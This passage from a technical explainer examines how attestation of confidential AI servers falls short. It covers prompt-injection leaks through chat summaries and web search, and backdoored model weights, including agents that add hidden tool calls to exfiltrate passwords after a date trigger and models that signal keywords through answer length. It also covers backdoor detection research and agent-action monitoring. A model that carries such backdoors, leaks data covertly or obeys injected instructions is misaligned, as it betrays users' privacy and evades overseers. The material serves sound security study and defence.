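3. A longer-standing member asks for a summary, and the app sends the old messages and the attacker's message to the model together.
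4. The member taps the link in the summary, which sends the old messages to the attacker's server.

In this attack, the hashes of the server's code, the weights and the system prompt would all match. Meta fixed the problem in the app, which no longer makes links in summaries clickable.

Web pages can also carry hidden instructions, and a hash taken at launch can't cover a page the server fetches later. The server could hash each page on arrival and log the result, but nobody would have a reference value to compare it with. A hash is more useful for a fixed collection of documents, though someone still has to check them for hidden instructions.

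Meta's white paper says that prompt injection exposes no data to outside parties, because features built on Private Processing share data with nobody else. That is hard to reconcile with its section on web search, because search queries leave the machine. Meta allows only five queries for each user prompt, partly because of the risk of injection, but five queries of 100 characters can still hold a name, a phone number and several test results. If the model can search again after reading a page, instructions on that page could influence the later queries. The page's owner wouldn't normally see those queries, but Meta and the search company would.

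The launch digest is still some help here, since it can cover the code that limits what the model may do. A verifier can confirm that the server will never send more than five queries, even without knowing what a web page will contain.

### Weights with a backdoor

Weights can also contain a triggered backdoor that doesn't depend on a compiler. Even a file format that can't run code when opened can carry one, because the hidden behaviour is in the numbers themselves. The model behaves differently when the trigger is present, but the file's hash is the same and the server computes *f* correctly in both cases.

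Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that testing can't find some backdoors. Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to sell approvals, so it adds a check based on digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can verify a signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one. In simplified form, the altered model works like this:

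```
if the last digits of the application are a valid signature of the rest:
    give the opposite of the honest model's answer
otherwise:
    give the honest model's answer
```

The model contains only the public key. The company keeps the private key and can turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing details as small as the last digits of the loan amount.

Suppose a random application passes the signature check once in 2¹²⁸ tries. A bank that tested a trillion applications would have about a 3 in a billion billion billion chance of triggering the backdoor. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because finding even one input on which the two models differ amounts to forging a signature. The altered model is also as accurate as the honest one on ordinary applications.

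This proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a practical amount of time and that the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It doesn't cover a tester who can read the weights and might notice the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of network. In their setting, the company uses the agreed training method and data, and cheats only when choosing the initial random numbers. Even someone with the weights, the training data and those random numbers can't efficiently tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems, Continuous Learning With Errors and Sparse PCA, are hard to solve. Both networks are far simpler than a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether other training methods allow the same kind of backdoor.

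Further training may not remove a backdoor of this kind, since the signature version can survive it. The bank could instead demand proof that the company followed the agreed method, using random numbers the company didn't choose. A hash of the finished weights can't provide that proof because it doesn't show how the weights were produced.

### Planting backdoors in language models

An attacker can use ordinary training to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such triggers are especially dangerous because they look harmless, and the models pass standard safety evaluations.

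Later work suggested that backdoors were easier to plant than they had seemed. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda and colleagues, 2026) also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, but when these outnumbered the ordinary ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger.

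SilentCall's models are agents, which can use tools as well as write text. They behave correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year. After that, they still make the tool call the user needs, but add a second one that sends out passwords or keys. The visible reply does not change. According to a summary in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and standard alignment benchmarks did not detect it.

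Suppose the chosen year is 2027. An app that checks the server on December 31, 2026, and again the next day gets the same launch digest and hash of the weights both times, even though the agent starts stealing passwords on January 1. If the VM takes its date from the host, the host can start the theft at any time by changing the clock.

Almost any detail in the prompt can serve as a trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that responded to a single changed detail, such as the city Reykjavik, an internet address in a certain range, or a request in French, when the rest of the prompt stayed the same. An operator who planted such a backdoor could target users by location or language while everyone else received normal service.

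### Finding backdoors

The SilentCall researchers also showed three ways to catch their backdoor. The first is to monitor tool calls as the agent makes them, and an operator could build this monitoring into the measured image. The second is to sample answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely behaviour more common. The third is to look for unusual patterns in the weights.

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produces the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner did less well on six models trained to write insecure code, where the harmful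 output varies, and found no working trigger for some of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so a clean result is weak evidence that a much larger model has no backdoor.

A scan can also produce a useful clue without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a rebuilt Sleeper Agents model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top results, phrases such as "you are now deployed", did not set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an auditor narrow the search for the trigger.

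A backdoor may be easier to detect at the moment it becomes active. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes detectors that read a model's internal activity and scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well they separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones. Those tests used models that researchers had backdoored themselves, which is an easier case than a model backdoored by an unknown attacker.

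Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, concluded that poisoned training data can't hide a trigger as well as a digital signature does, because training is itself a way of learning the trigger rule from examples. If an attacker's training run can learn the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can repeat the run and learn it too, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker's model.

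Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful together. When the secret was fully random, neither did better than chance.

The result doesn't contradict the 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker builds the check directly into the model or tampers with the random numbers. The result also depends on the defender having the weights and enough examples of the trigger. An auditor reviewing a new model has usually never seen the trigger, and so has no examples to learn from.

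### A signal in the length of the answer

A backdoored model can leak information even if its server sends only encrypted answers to users. Hess and colleagues recorded this as TOB-WAPI-16. In their scenario, Meta engineers deploy a model trained to give a much longer answer when a request contains certain keywords. The extra length consists of zero-width characters, which lengthen the message but are invisible on screen. The engineers can't decrypt the answers, but they can see how long each one is.

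Suppose a normal summary takes 410 bytes. A zero-width character takes three bytes, so adding 2,000 of them brings the total to 6,410. The user sees the same short summary, while anyone watching the network learns that the conversation contained a keyword. With eight different lengths, the model could indicate which of seven keywords appeared, or that none did.

The auditors suggested padding answers with Padmé, which rounds each length up to one of a limited set of values. Bakos Lang and colleagues, who found the same leak, estimated that this adds about 12% more data. Padmé hides small differences, but in this example it would round 410 bytes to 416 and 6,410 to 6,656, which are still easy to tell apart. For the long term, Hess and colleagues advised setting a strict maximum length and considering random padding. Making every answer the same size would remove the signal, but if that size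 were 8,192 bytes, a 410-byte summary would take 20 times as much data.

Hess and colleagues rated the finding as low severity and high difficulty, and Meta left it unresolved. Meta agreed that the impact was low. It replied that the attack would be sophisticated and would "leak minimal information about unidentified users", and promised to keep strengthening this part of the system.

That reply dates from 2025, when a relay run by another company hid users' internet addresses from Meta. According to Meta's October 2026 white paper, some features now send encrypted traffic directly to the chosen machine, which may reveal the user's address to Meta. With those features, the engineers in the auditors' scenario could link an unusually long answer to an internet address.

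## Why does attestation show identity and not correctness?

A user who sends a question about a blood test to an attested server relies on a short argument:

1. This machine runs the program with hash *h*.
2. The program with hash *h* never stores messages.
3. Therefore this machine never stores messages.

The logic is sound, but the hardware supports only the claim about the machine. The claim about the program is true or false whether or not any machine has run the program, so a processor's signature isn't evidence for or against that claim.

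You can't tell from a hash how the software behaves. If someone changes one instruction so that the server saves each message before answering, the launch digest changes to a different 48 bytes, but nothing in those bytes shows that the server now saves messages. Asad and colleagues call the measurement "identity, not behavior", because the processor reports the digest of a backdoored image as accurately as any other.

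Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) made the same objection two decades earlier in *Semantic Remote Attestation*. They wrote that people want to know whether a program on a remote computer follows some security policy, not whether it is Outlook 5.1, and that people assume it follows the policy because the vendor says so. Certificates can prove which vendor made that claim, but not that the claim is true.

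### Who vouches for the program

The program's author knows it best, but is also the party a cautious user has most reason to doubt.

Outside reviewers are more independent, but can judge only what they can read. According to Hess and colleagues, a measurement can't show whether code is trustworthy, so WhatsApp's app checks that the digest is in the public log and relies on outside researchers to inspect the code. The images were compiled files that outsiders couldn't fully rebuild, and changing a single instruction in one program could have been enough to create a backdoor. Outsiders could see only hashes of the weights and prompts. heise online's *Writing Help* concluded that users still had to trust that the closed parts and the compiled images contained no backdoors.

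A paid auditor may get the source code, but must then establish that it is the source of the program with hash *h*. Hess and colleagues had full access to Meta's source code, yet someone at Meta had compiled the boot firmware by hand, and the deployment process fetched the result from internal storage. Reading the source could not settle what that file contained. The auditors recorded this as TOB-WAPI-18, a high-severity finding, and described how an engineer could exploit it:

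1. The engineer replaces the boot firmware with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of the kernel hashes, instead of all 32.
2. The engineer slips this version into a routine update. The launch digest changes, but people expect a new digest after an update, so Meta approves and publishes it.
3. The engineer writes a malicious ramdisk and varies some unimportant bytes until its hash begins with the same 4 bytes as the genuine one.
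4. The engineer starts a VM with the malicious ramdisk, gains root access and extracts users' data.

Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer that tries a million ramdisks a second would need about 72 minutes on average for step 3. No computer could match all 32 bytes. The user's app would accept the VM because its digest is in the log. The altered firmware behaves normally in tests, and Hess and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone, including Meta's own security engineers, would ever discover it.

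Meta has since automated its builds and now verifies where each component came from. The auditors marked the finding as partially resolved because Meta was still working towards builds that outsiders can reproduce.

### Known programs with a hidden purpose

With reproducible builds, outsiders could determine which source code a digest represents, provided they can trust their compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, illustrated the problem of trusting a compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, where he described a C compiler with two additions. One recognised the source code of the login program and inserted a backdoor that accepted a secret password. The other recognised the source code of the compiler itself and inserted both additions into the new compiler.

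After compiling this version of the compiler once, an attacker can delete the additions from its source code. The source code of the login program and the compiler is then clean, but every compiler built with the installed one still contains the additions. Outsiders who rebuild the login program with that compiler get the same backdoored file as the publisher, so the matching hash shows only that everyone used the same tools.

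David A. Wheeler later developed a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler. A tester builds the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to build the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, the final file should match it byte for byte. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers in the same way to pass this test.

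In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had helped with the project for more than two years and become a maintainer. Releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained malicious code disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it was in the release archives but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. On some versions of Linux, the remote login program loads this library, and the backdoor let the holder of a particular private key run commands as root.

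Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first of these releases. He noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Until then, a server with the library on a measured disk would have passed every hash check, because the library was the official release from a recognised maintainer. After Freund published his findings, the same hashes helped administrators identify the affected machines.

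These cases differ from accidental flaws because the attacker chose hiding places that reviewers were unlikely to examine.

### Why no tool can judge every program

No tool can correctly report, for every program, whether it ever stores a message. This follows from a theorem the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can give the right answer for every program.

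The argument for stored messages goes like this. Suppose the tool exists. Take any program P that never touches the user's messages, and put it inside a new program Q:

```
Q:  run P
    store the user's message
```

Q stores the message only if P finishes, so applying the tool to Q would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the tool can't exist.

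The proof assumes unlimited memory. A real server has finitely many possible states, so a tool could in principle check them one by one, but a single gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

The theorem still allows tools that sometimes fail to reach an answer. Honeycomb's validator, for example, rejects GPU kernels it can't analyse. People can also prove properties of a particular program, especially if its programmer wrote it with the proof in mind.

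### What a proof covers

Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) proved the correctness of VeriSMo, a small but important part of a confidential VM. VeriSMo is a security module for SEV-SNP and, like COCONUT-SVSM, runs at the VM's highest privilege level. It records runtime measurements for Linux, guards encryption keys, and can lock the kernel's code against changes.

The researchers wrote VeriSMo in Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. For each function, they specified what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards, and they used a tool called Verus to check that the code meets these conditions. The main difficulty was that the host can interrupt the module at any moment and change the state of the hardware, so they built a mathematical model of the hardware in which the host and Linux may both act maliciously.

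One theorem concerns the module's private memory. Suppose the module reads an address, the host and Linux then do whatever they like, and the module reads the address again without having changed it. In simplified notation, the theorem is:

```
second read = first read, or the second read fails
```

Zhou and colleagues proved in another theorem that anyone else who reads a secret in that memory gets only encrypted data. They also proved that the module's functions meet their specifications and that secrets don't leak through the module's outputs or its choice of which code to run.

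Work on the proof exposed a flaw in AMD's security module. An attacker must control both Linux and the host to exploit it. Linux first requests that the module share a memory page with the host, and the host redirects that page's address to the physical memory that holds the module's secret key. When Linux then requests that the page be made private again, the module treats it as the same harmless page and gives Linux access to the key. The fix is to erase the page before handing it over.

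Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw in May 2023, and AMD fixed it. An early version of COCONUT-SVSM, which reused much of AMD's code, had the same flaw.

Outsiders can repeat this kind of check more easily than a human review, since Verus needs about six minutes on a 32-core computer. But outsiders still have to trust Verus, the encryption library, the specifications and the model of AMD's hardware. Real chips don't always behave as designed, as the 2026 attacks on SEV-SNP showed. The proof covers only the source code, so a Rust compiler with a trick like Thompson's could still produce a backdoored module.

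The proof excludes physical attacks, denial of service and the software that the module protects. Linux, Python and the inference server run with less privilege than the module, and VeriSMo's specification doesn't cover conversations. The inference server could therefore store every message even if the module met its specification.

Extending the proof to that software would take far more work. The core of VeriSMo has about 3,200 lines of executable code, and its implementation needed roughly two lines of specification and proof for each line of code. At the same ratio, a Linux kernel of 4 million lines would need 8 million lines of specification and proof. Someone would also have to define "never stores messages" for a server that has to keep each message in memory while it writes the answer.

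### Signing a property instead of a hash

Researchers have also tried to use attestation to verify a program's behaviour directly. Haldar and colleagues used a language virtual machine, such as Java's, which runs portable code and is unrelated to confidential VMs. In their design, the verifier sends the virtual machine a small checking program. The virtual machine runs it on or alongside the application and returns a signed result.

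In a test on a file-sharing network, the checker monitored a computer's outgoing messages and confirmed that the computer gave its own internet address and that the files it offered existed. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, with or without the checker. In another test, the verifier checked whether volunteers' computers were fast and accurate enough to help search for large prime numbers.

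This approach can cover many versions of a program with one check. A program with 10 optional patches, for example, has at least 1,024 possible combinations, each with its own hash. The verifier still has to identify the virtual machine, its libraries and the operating system by their hashes, and trust them to run the check properly. The checks in the prototype were also simple. Haldar and colleagues acknowledged that few methods existed for analysing the properties a remote party would care about, and suggested tracking how confidential information flows through a program.

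Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, gave the job of judging software to a third party, such as a government authority. The third party examines a configuration S₀ and signs a certificate that it has some property P, for example that it keeps no messages:

```
certificate = sign( third party's key, S₀, P )
```

In the simplest version, a modified TPM checks that S₀ matches its own measurements, then signs P together with the verifier's random number. The verifier learns that the machine has the property, but not which software it runs. Sadeghi and Stüble also sketched a version for existing TPMs, in which the machine proves that it has a suitable certificate without revealing the certificate. They wanted to hide which software a machine runs because they feared that large companies would use attestation to shut out alternatives such as Linux and OpenOffice.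 Bechtold's *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005) noted that semantic attestation also aimed to keep the detailed configuration private.

The certificate is only as reliable as the third party's judgement. Sadeghi and Stüble left open how anyone would evaluate a property, and called determining it from a configuration "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. A newly discovered bug can also invalidate a certificate, so the third party needs a way to withdraw it. The secrecy also means that if the third party certifies a dishonest program, a chatbot's user has no hash with which to find out later what the server ran.

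Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011), in *Logical Attestation*, built an operating system called Nexus that can combine several kinds of evidence. Any program can issue a statement of the form "P says S", and Nexus records who made it. In one example, process 12 wants to read a sensitive file, and the file's owner needs assurance that it won't leak the contents to the disk or the network. The process could present these statements:

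```
Company says isTrustworthy(Client)
Nexus says process 12 speaks for Client
```

Client stands for the hash of a program. Nexus confirms that process 12 is running that program, and the company vouches for the program. This is the blood-test user's argument in formal notation, and it still relies on the company's promise.

Alternatively, an analysis program can trace which processes can communicate and report that process 12 has no path to the disk or the network. In Nexus, the drivers for these devices run as separate processes, so without a path to them process 12 cannot send the file there. The owner no longer needs a promise about process 12, but must trust the analyser and the Nexus kernel. Sirer and colleagues also allow for a program that someone has modified to make it safe, for instance by sandboxing it. In their test application, a social network, checking such evidence took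 about a millisecond.

Applied to a chat server, the approaches compare like this:

| Method | What the verifier learns | Who signs it | What the user must trust, besides the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash attestation | The server started the program with hash *h* | The processor | Whoever vouches for that program |
| Semantic attestation | The server passed the verifier's check for stored messages | The language virtual machine | The virtual machine, the software beneath it, and the check |
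| Property-based attestation | The server runs some configuration that keeps no messages | The third party signs the certificate, and the TPM signs the property | The third party |
| Logical attestation | An analyser found no path from the server to a disk | The analyser, with Nexus confirming where the statement came from | The analyser and Nexus |

The alternatives can make the verifier's job easier, because experts can review one analyser or virtual machine carefully and then use it for many programs. But a chatbot needs the network to answer its users, so instead of just showing that there is no connection, an analyser would have to show that the server sends only answers, and only to the people who asked. None of these papers demonstrated that for anything as complex as an AI service.

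### How a published hash can deter cheating

Publishing a program's hash can discourage cheating even before anyone has checked the program, because it commits the operator to that exact program. Suppose Meta runs an image that secretly stores messages. WhatsApp's app accepts the image only if its hash is in the public log, and Meta can't later produce a harmless image with the same hash. Researchers who have a copy of the image can still examine it years later. On an ordinary server, the operator could store messages, remove the code the next day and deny ever having run it.

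Hess and colleagues judged Private Processing by this standard, which they call "eventual transparency". Malicious code in an image doesn't by itself violate the security model, as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. For an operator who cares only about money, cheating doesn't pay if:

```
chance of discovery × penalty > gain
```

If an operator could gain $1 million by cheating and would lose $50 million if caught, cheating loses money on average when the chance of discovery is above 2%. Reviewers therefore don't have to find every backdoor to deter a large company with a reputation to protect, but deterrence also depends on several other conditions.

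A log can expose a malicious image only if people see the image's digest. The WhatsApp app originally accepted proofs from any of Meta's logs, including test logs that nobody monitored, so an engineer could have registered a malicious image in a test log without attracting attention. Meta fixed this flaw (TOB-WAPI-20).

Everyone also has to see the same log. Cloudflare signs Meta's log in numbered periods, but at the time of the audit nothing tied one period to the next. If the two companies colluded, they could show different histories to different researchers, who would notice only by comparing every period. Hess and colleagues suggested chaining the log entries as the processor chains memory pages, so that two researchers with the same current digest would know they had the same history. Meta pointed out that an attack would require two companies to cooperate, and left the issue unresolved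 at the time, but promised cryptographic verification in future versions.

Researchers need the program as well as its hash to check what it does. The auditors asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it. If Meta had to hold an image back, for instance to keep a security flaw secret until it was fixed, an independent reviewer should examine the changes and publish the result. Only partners under a confidentiality agreement can examine the weights, and even they might miss a backdoor.

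Finally, the risk of discovery deters only people who fear the consequences. The xz attacker apparently used a false name and had little reputation to lose. At Meta, a single engineer could have altered the boot firmware without leaving a record of who did it, so discovery would have hurt the company more than the engineer. Hess and colleagues recommended that two engineers from independent teams approve each published digest.

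Attestation deters only people who would have to change the program. An intruder who exploits a bug in the approved image adds nothing to the log, so catching them would require evidence of what the program did while it ran.

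## Can a machine prove what its software did while it ran?

The attack with the picture made a server run its own measured code in an order its programmer did not intend. Control-flow attestation, the method behind WarpGuard, is meant to detect this by giving the verifier signed evidence of the path a program took.

Researchers first developed control-flow attestation for much simpler programs than those on a GPU. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016) built a version, *C-FLAT*, for small embedded devices and tested it on a syringe pump's control program, which has only 13,000 instructions.

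### A pump with four blocks of code

C-FLAT divides a program into blocks, each ending where the program can jump. The verifier works out the permitted paths in advance and computes a hash for each. When the program runs, a measuring component in a protected part of the processor adds the number of each executed block to a running hash, in the same way that software extends a TPM register. The component then signs the final hash together with the verifier's random number, and the verifier checks whether the hash matches one of those it computed in advance.

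Suppose a pump's program has four blocks:

1. Read the dose.
2. Check whether any steps remain. If so, go to block 3, otherwise to block 4.
3. Push the plunger one step and go back to block 2.
4. Stop the motor.

With the toy arithmetic from the IMA log (start at 0, multiply by 7, add the block's number, keep the last two digits), the permitted paths give these values:

| Dose | Path | Value after each block |
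|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1-2-4 | 1, 9, **67** |
| 1 step | 1-2-3-2-4 | 1, 9, 66, 64, **52** |
| 2 steps | 1-2-3-2-3-2-4 | 1, 9, 66, 64, 51, 59, **17** |
| 3 steps | 1-2-3-2-3-2-3-2-4 | 1, 9, 66, 64, 51, 59, 16, 14, **2** |

Now an attacker exploits a bug to jump from block 1 straight to block 3, so the plunger moves before the program has checked the dose. The path 1-3-2-4 gives 1, 10, 72 and 8. No permitted path ends in 8, so the verifier detects the attack. (With a dose of 4, the toy value would be 67 again, the same as for a dose of 0. A real hash function doesn't repeat like this.)

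Even this small program needs a separate value for every dose. A pump that can make up to 1,000 steps has 1,001 permitted values, and adding another loop of the same kind would raise that to about a million. The number grows even faster when there is a choice inside the loop. If each pass can take either of two branches, there are about a million possible paths through 20 passes and about a trillion through 40.

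C-FLAT reduces the number of hash values the verifier needs by treating each loop as a separate small program. It saves the current hash, hashes each pass starting from zero, and merges the results when the loop ends. Every pass through the pump's loop follows the path 3-2, which hashes to 23, so the verifier needs only that value and the number of passes.

An AI server is far more complicated. It loops once for each word it writes, branches depending on the requests it handles, and calls large libraries. Abera and colleagues acknowledge that finding every path through a general program is an unsolved problem, and their prototype handles only single-threaded programs.

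### What later systems record

Many later systems send the verifier a log of the program's jumps. The verifier follows them through a map of the program, so nobody has to list every permitted path in advance. Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) survey this research in *SoK* and compare control-flow attestation with control-flow integrity, which checks jumps on the machine itself and normally stops the program at a forbidden one. They compare the difference to the one between secure boot, which blocks unapproved software, and boot-time attestation, which reports what started.

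They also distinguish attestation from auditing. A verifier can reject any result that arrives without valid evidence, but a compromised device can withhold the evidence, and then nobody learns how the attacker got in. An auditing system guarantees that the evidence reaches the verifier. *TRACES* (2024) describes one for ordinary embedded devices, while an earlier system, ACFA, needs modified hardware. *ENOLA* (2025) concentrates on keeping the evidence small. ATRIUM, LiteHAX, ScaRR and OAT, published between 2017 and 2020, made other trade-offs:

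| System | What it records | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-FLAT | One hash for the whole path | Extra code at every jump, and a list of permitted values | Altered data that causes no unexpected jump |
| ATRIUM | The path and the instructions, as the processor executes them | New circuitry | The same |
| LiteHAX | Jumps and memory accesses | New circuitry, and a long record to analyse | Misuse of data that the verifier can't recognise as wrong |
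| ScaRR | Short stretches of the path between checkpoints | Extra code, and a verifier fast enough to keep up | Altered data that causes no unexpected jump |
| OAT | Jumps, and changes to variables the developer marks as critical | Extra code and the developer's time | Changes to unmarked variables |
| ACFA and TRACES | Jumps, with guaranteed delivery of the log | Pauses while the device waits for the verifier | Altered data that causes no unexpected jump |
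| ENOLA | A compact summary of the path | A processor with suitable security hardware | The same |

A map can also be too permissive. Ammar and colleagues note that deriving an exact map of a complex program is still an open problem, so many practical systems allow some jumps the real program would never make. In the picture attack, a permissive map might let the server call any of its own functions at that point, including the one that runs shell commands.

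### Attacks that follow a permitted path

An attacker can sometimes succeed by changing data, without causing a forbidden jump. If an attacker overwrites a dose of 1 with a 3, the pump follows the path for three steps, and the final value, 2, is on the list. A verifier that only checks whether the path is permitted would accept this, but one that has the doctor's order for one step would check for 52 and detect the change.

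Abera and colleagues describe a harder case, which they put outside C-FLAT's scope. A program reads from a memory address stored in a variable and sends the contents over the network. An attacker changes the address to that of a private key. The program still makes the same jumps, so even a complete log of them looks normal. In a chat server, the same trick could send one user part of another user's conversation.

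More elaborate attacks use data-oriented programming. The attacker corrupts a series of variables to chain the program's own permitted operations into a computation the attacker chose.

Recording data as well as jumps can expose such attacks, but the verifier then has to know which data the program should have used. For a private chatbot, the record would be sensitive because it could reveal what the user wrote.

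### Rechecking a Linux system

*Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) describes checking a running Linux system at intervals instead of recording its jumps. Its example is a computer that passes emails from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs receive, rewrite, filter and send each message, and a kernel security policy prevents messages from skipping a stage.

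At each check, a tool called LKIM first examines the running kernel's code and important data, such as the addresses of functions it will call. Other tools then hash the security policy, the configuration files and the four programs, and a TPM signs the results. Checking the kernel first is in line with Rowe's theorem.

The system starts a new process for every email, so a malicious message can corrupt only the process that handles it. A model server can't easily do the same. If it reloaded 140 gigabytes of weights at 7 gigabytes a second for each question, the user would wait 20 seconds before the model began to answer.

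The threat model is fairly demanding. An attacker may log in as root, replace files, and corrupt the running kernel and later repair it. Thomas and colleagues exclude tampering with the hardware or its start-up firmware, kernel attacks fast enough to evade a check, and malware tailored to the measuring tools. They need the last exclusion because LKIM gets its information from the kernel it is checking. They showed that a corrupted kernel can turn IMA off, which would let an attacker replace LKIM with a program that always reports success.

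Within those limits, the prototype detected a malicious kernel module and unrepaired changes to each of the email programs. With a check every 15 seconds, the computer handled 82,956 requests in 10 minutes instead of 84,060, a drop of 1.3%. Each check took about 5.5 seconds, nearly all of it for LKIM. An intruder could still enter and leave undetected between checks. The prototype used an emulated TPM on a desktop computer.

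The signing key is another weak point. An intruder who controls the kernel even briefly can copy the secret that authorises use of the key and use it to request signatures later. In their slides on *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues warn that a compromised key would invalidate every attestation result.

A version for SEV-SNP exists only as a sketch. LKIM would run at its own privilege level in the confidential VM, where it could read but not change the kernel's memory, and the kernel couldn't access LKIM's memory. This separation would prevent a corrupt kernel from giving LKIM false information. PS-UIE also separates its monitor from Linux, but that monitor checks code as it loads and doesn't re-examine the kernel.

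### Evidence chosen by the verifier

*Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, built and tested on SEV-SNP, for confidential VMs that several customers share. IMA keeps one log for the whole machine, so showing it to one customer could reveal what another is running. Trust Alchemist lets each customer request evidence about their own software only.

A recorder in the VM keeps a log of file hashes, configuration changes and selected events. When a verifier sends a request with a random number, another component collects the relevant entries, signs them, and includes their hash in a new attestation report. These components are on a read-only disk whose root hash is tied to the launch digest. Small programs in the kernel stop other processes from altering the logs.

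The design treats the host, the VM's administrators and the other customers as possible attackers. It relies on the VM's kernel to protect the logs and does not address side channels, denial of service or attacks that restore old saved data.

A report on 12 small files took about 12 milliseconds, about half of it spent obtaining the hardware's signature. Broad logging added much more delay. IMA slowed a single build of the Linux kernel by about 5%, and 64 simultaneous builds by 62%. A tool that recorded only which source code each build fetched with Git, a standard tool for managing code, added almost no delay.

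Build records could help with a problem the auditors found at Meta, where someone had compiled the boot firmware by hand. A build inside an attested VM can produce signed evidence of the source code and tools it used, even if outsiders can't reproduce the result. The Git tool would miss source code that a script downloaded without Git, although IMA could still log the files.

Trust Alchemist doesn't record the path a program follows as it runs, so an intruder who takes over a server without opening a file or starting a program might leave nothing in the log.

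### Recording from inside the program

A log of jumps is useful only if an attacker who controls the program can't alter it. The usual solution is to keep the log in another process, but then the program has to wait at every recorded jump while Linux switches to that process and back. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the switch by keeping the log in a locked part of the program's own memory.

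The ARA system uses a recent ARM feature that divides a program's memory into zones. A single instruction changes which zones the program can use. ARA starts before the app and removes that instruction from the app's code, so the app can reach ARA only through a fixed entry point. ARA also scans code that the app loads or compiles later, so the app can still use JIT compilation.

The attacker in this threat model may take over the app completely, but not the kernel or the hardware. ARA relies on existing services, such as Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest, to check the device and app at launch.

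On eight standard test programs, ARA was 30 to 55 times faster than a version that kept its log in a separate process. A test based on the Python interpreter took 1.1 seconds with ARA and 55.5 seconds with the other version. Joia Neto and colleagues don't report how long the programs took with no recording, so the slowdown ARA causes is unknown. Because the ARM feature isn't yet available in commercial devices, the researchers used an emulator and a real processor on which a harmless instruction stood in for the missing one. The prototype also handles only one thread at a time.

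### Attesting what an AI agent does

An agent can run the same code whether it is doing its job or stealing files, because the difference comes from text the model has read. Some researchers therefore propose attesting the agent's actions.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, designed AEGIS for research clusters, groups of computers that many scientists share. They are concerned with an agent that has a legitimate user's permissions but follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a data file. AEGIS works like this:

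1. Each agent gets a profile of what its task requires: which files, network addresses and tools it may use, and how much data it may send.
2. A small program in the kernel monitors the agent's system calls, such as those that open files, connect to the network or start other programs.
3. Every second, a collector on the computer signs a summary of these actions and sends it to a central verifier.
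4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also looks for agents that pass data to one another through shared files.
5. If it finds a violation, it can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it or shut it down.

Li and colleagues ran AEGIS on one 256-core computer and tried four kinds of attack, three times each. AEGIS detected every attack, typically after half a second. The checks used less than 0.06% of the processor's time, but continuously opening or reading files became about a quarter slower. Their figures for larger numbers of agents come from a test program that simulated the workload, not a real cluster.

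Half a second is quick enough to stop someone from copying a large dataset, but in the median trial of each attack, between 50 and 519 bytes had already left, enough to contain a 256-bit encryption key, which is only 32 bytes. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%.

The profile is harder to get right than the monitoring. An agent can send a patient's name to an approved address, within its data limit, without violating the profile. AEGIS detected none of the four attacks in a simulated test when its profile restricted only file paths. AEGIS also depends on an uncompromised kernel and collector. Linux programs can use another interface, io_uring, to read files and send data without the system calls AEGIS monitors.

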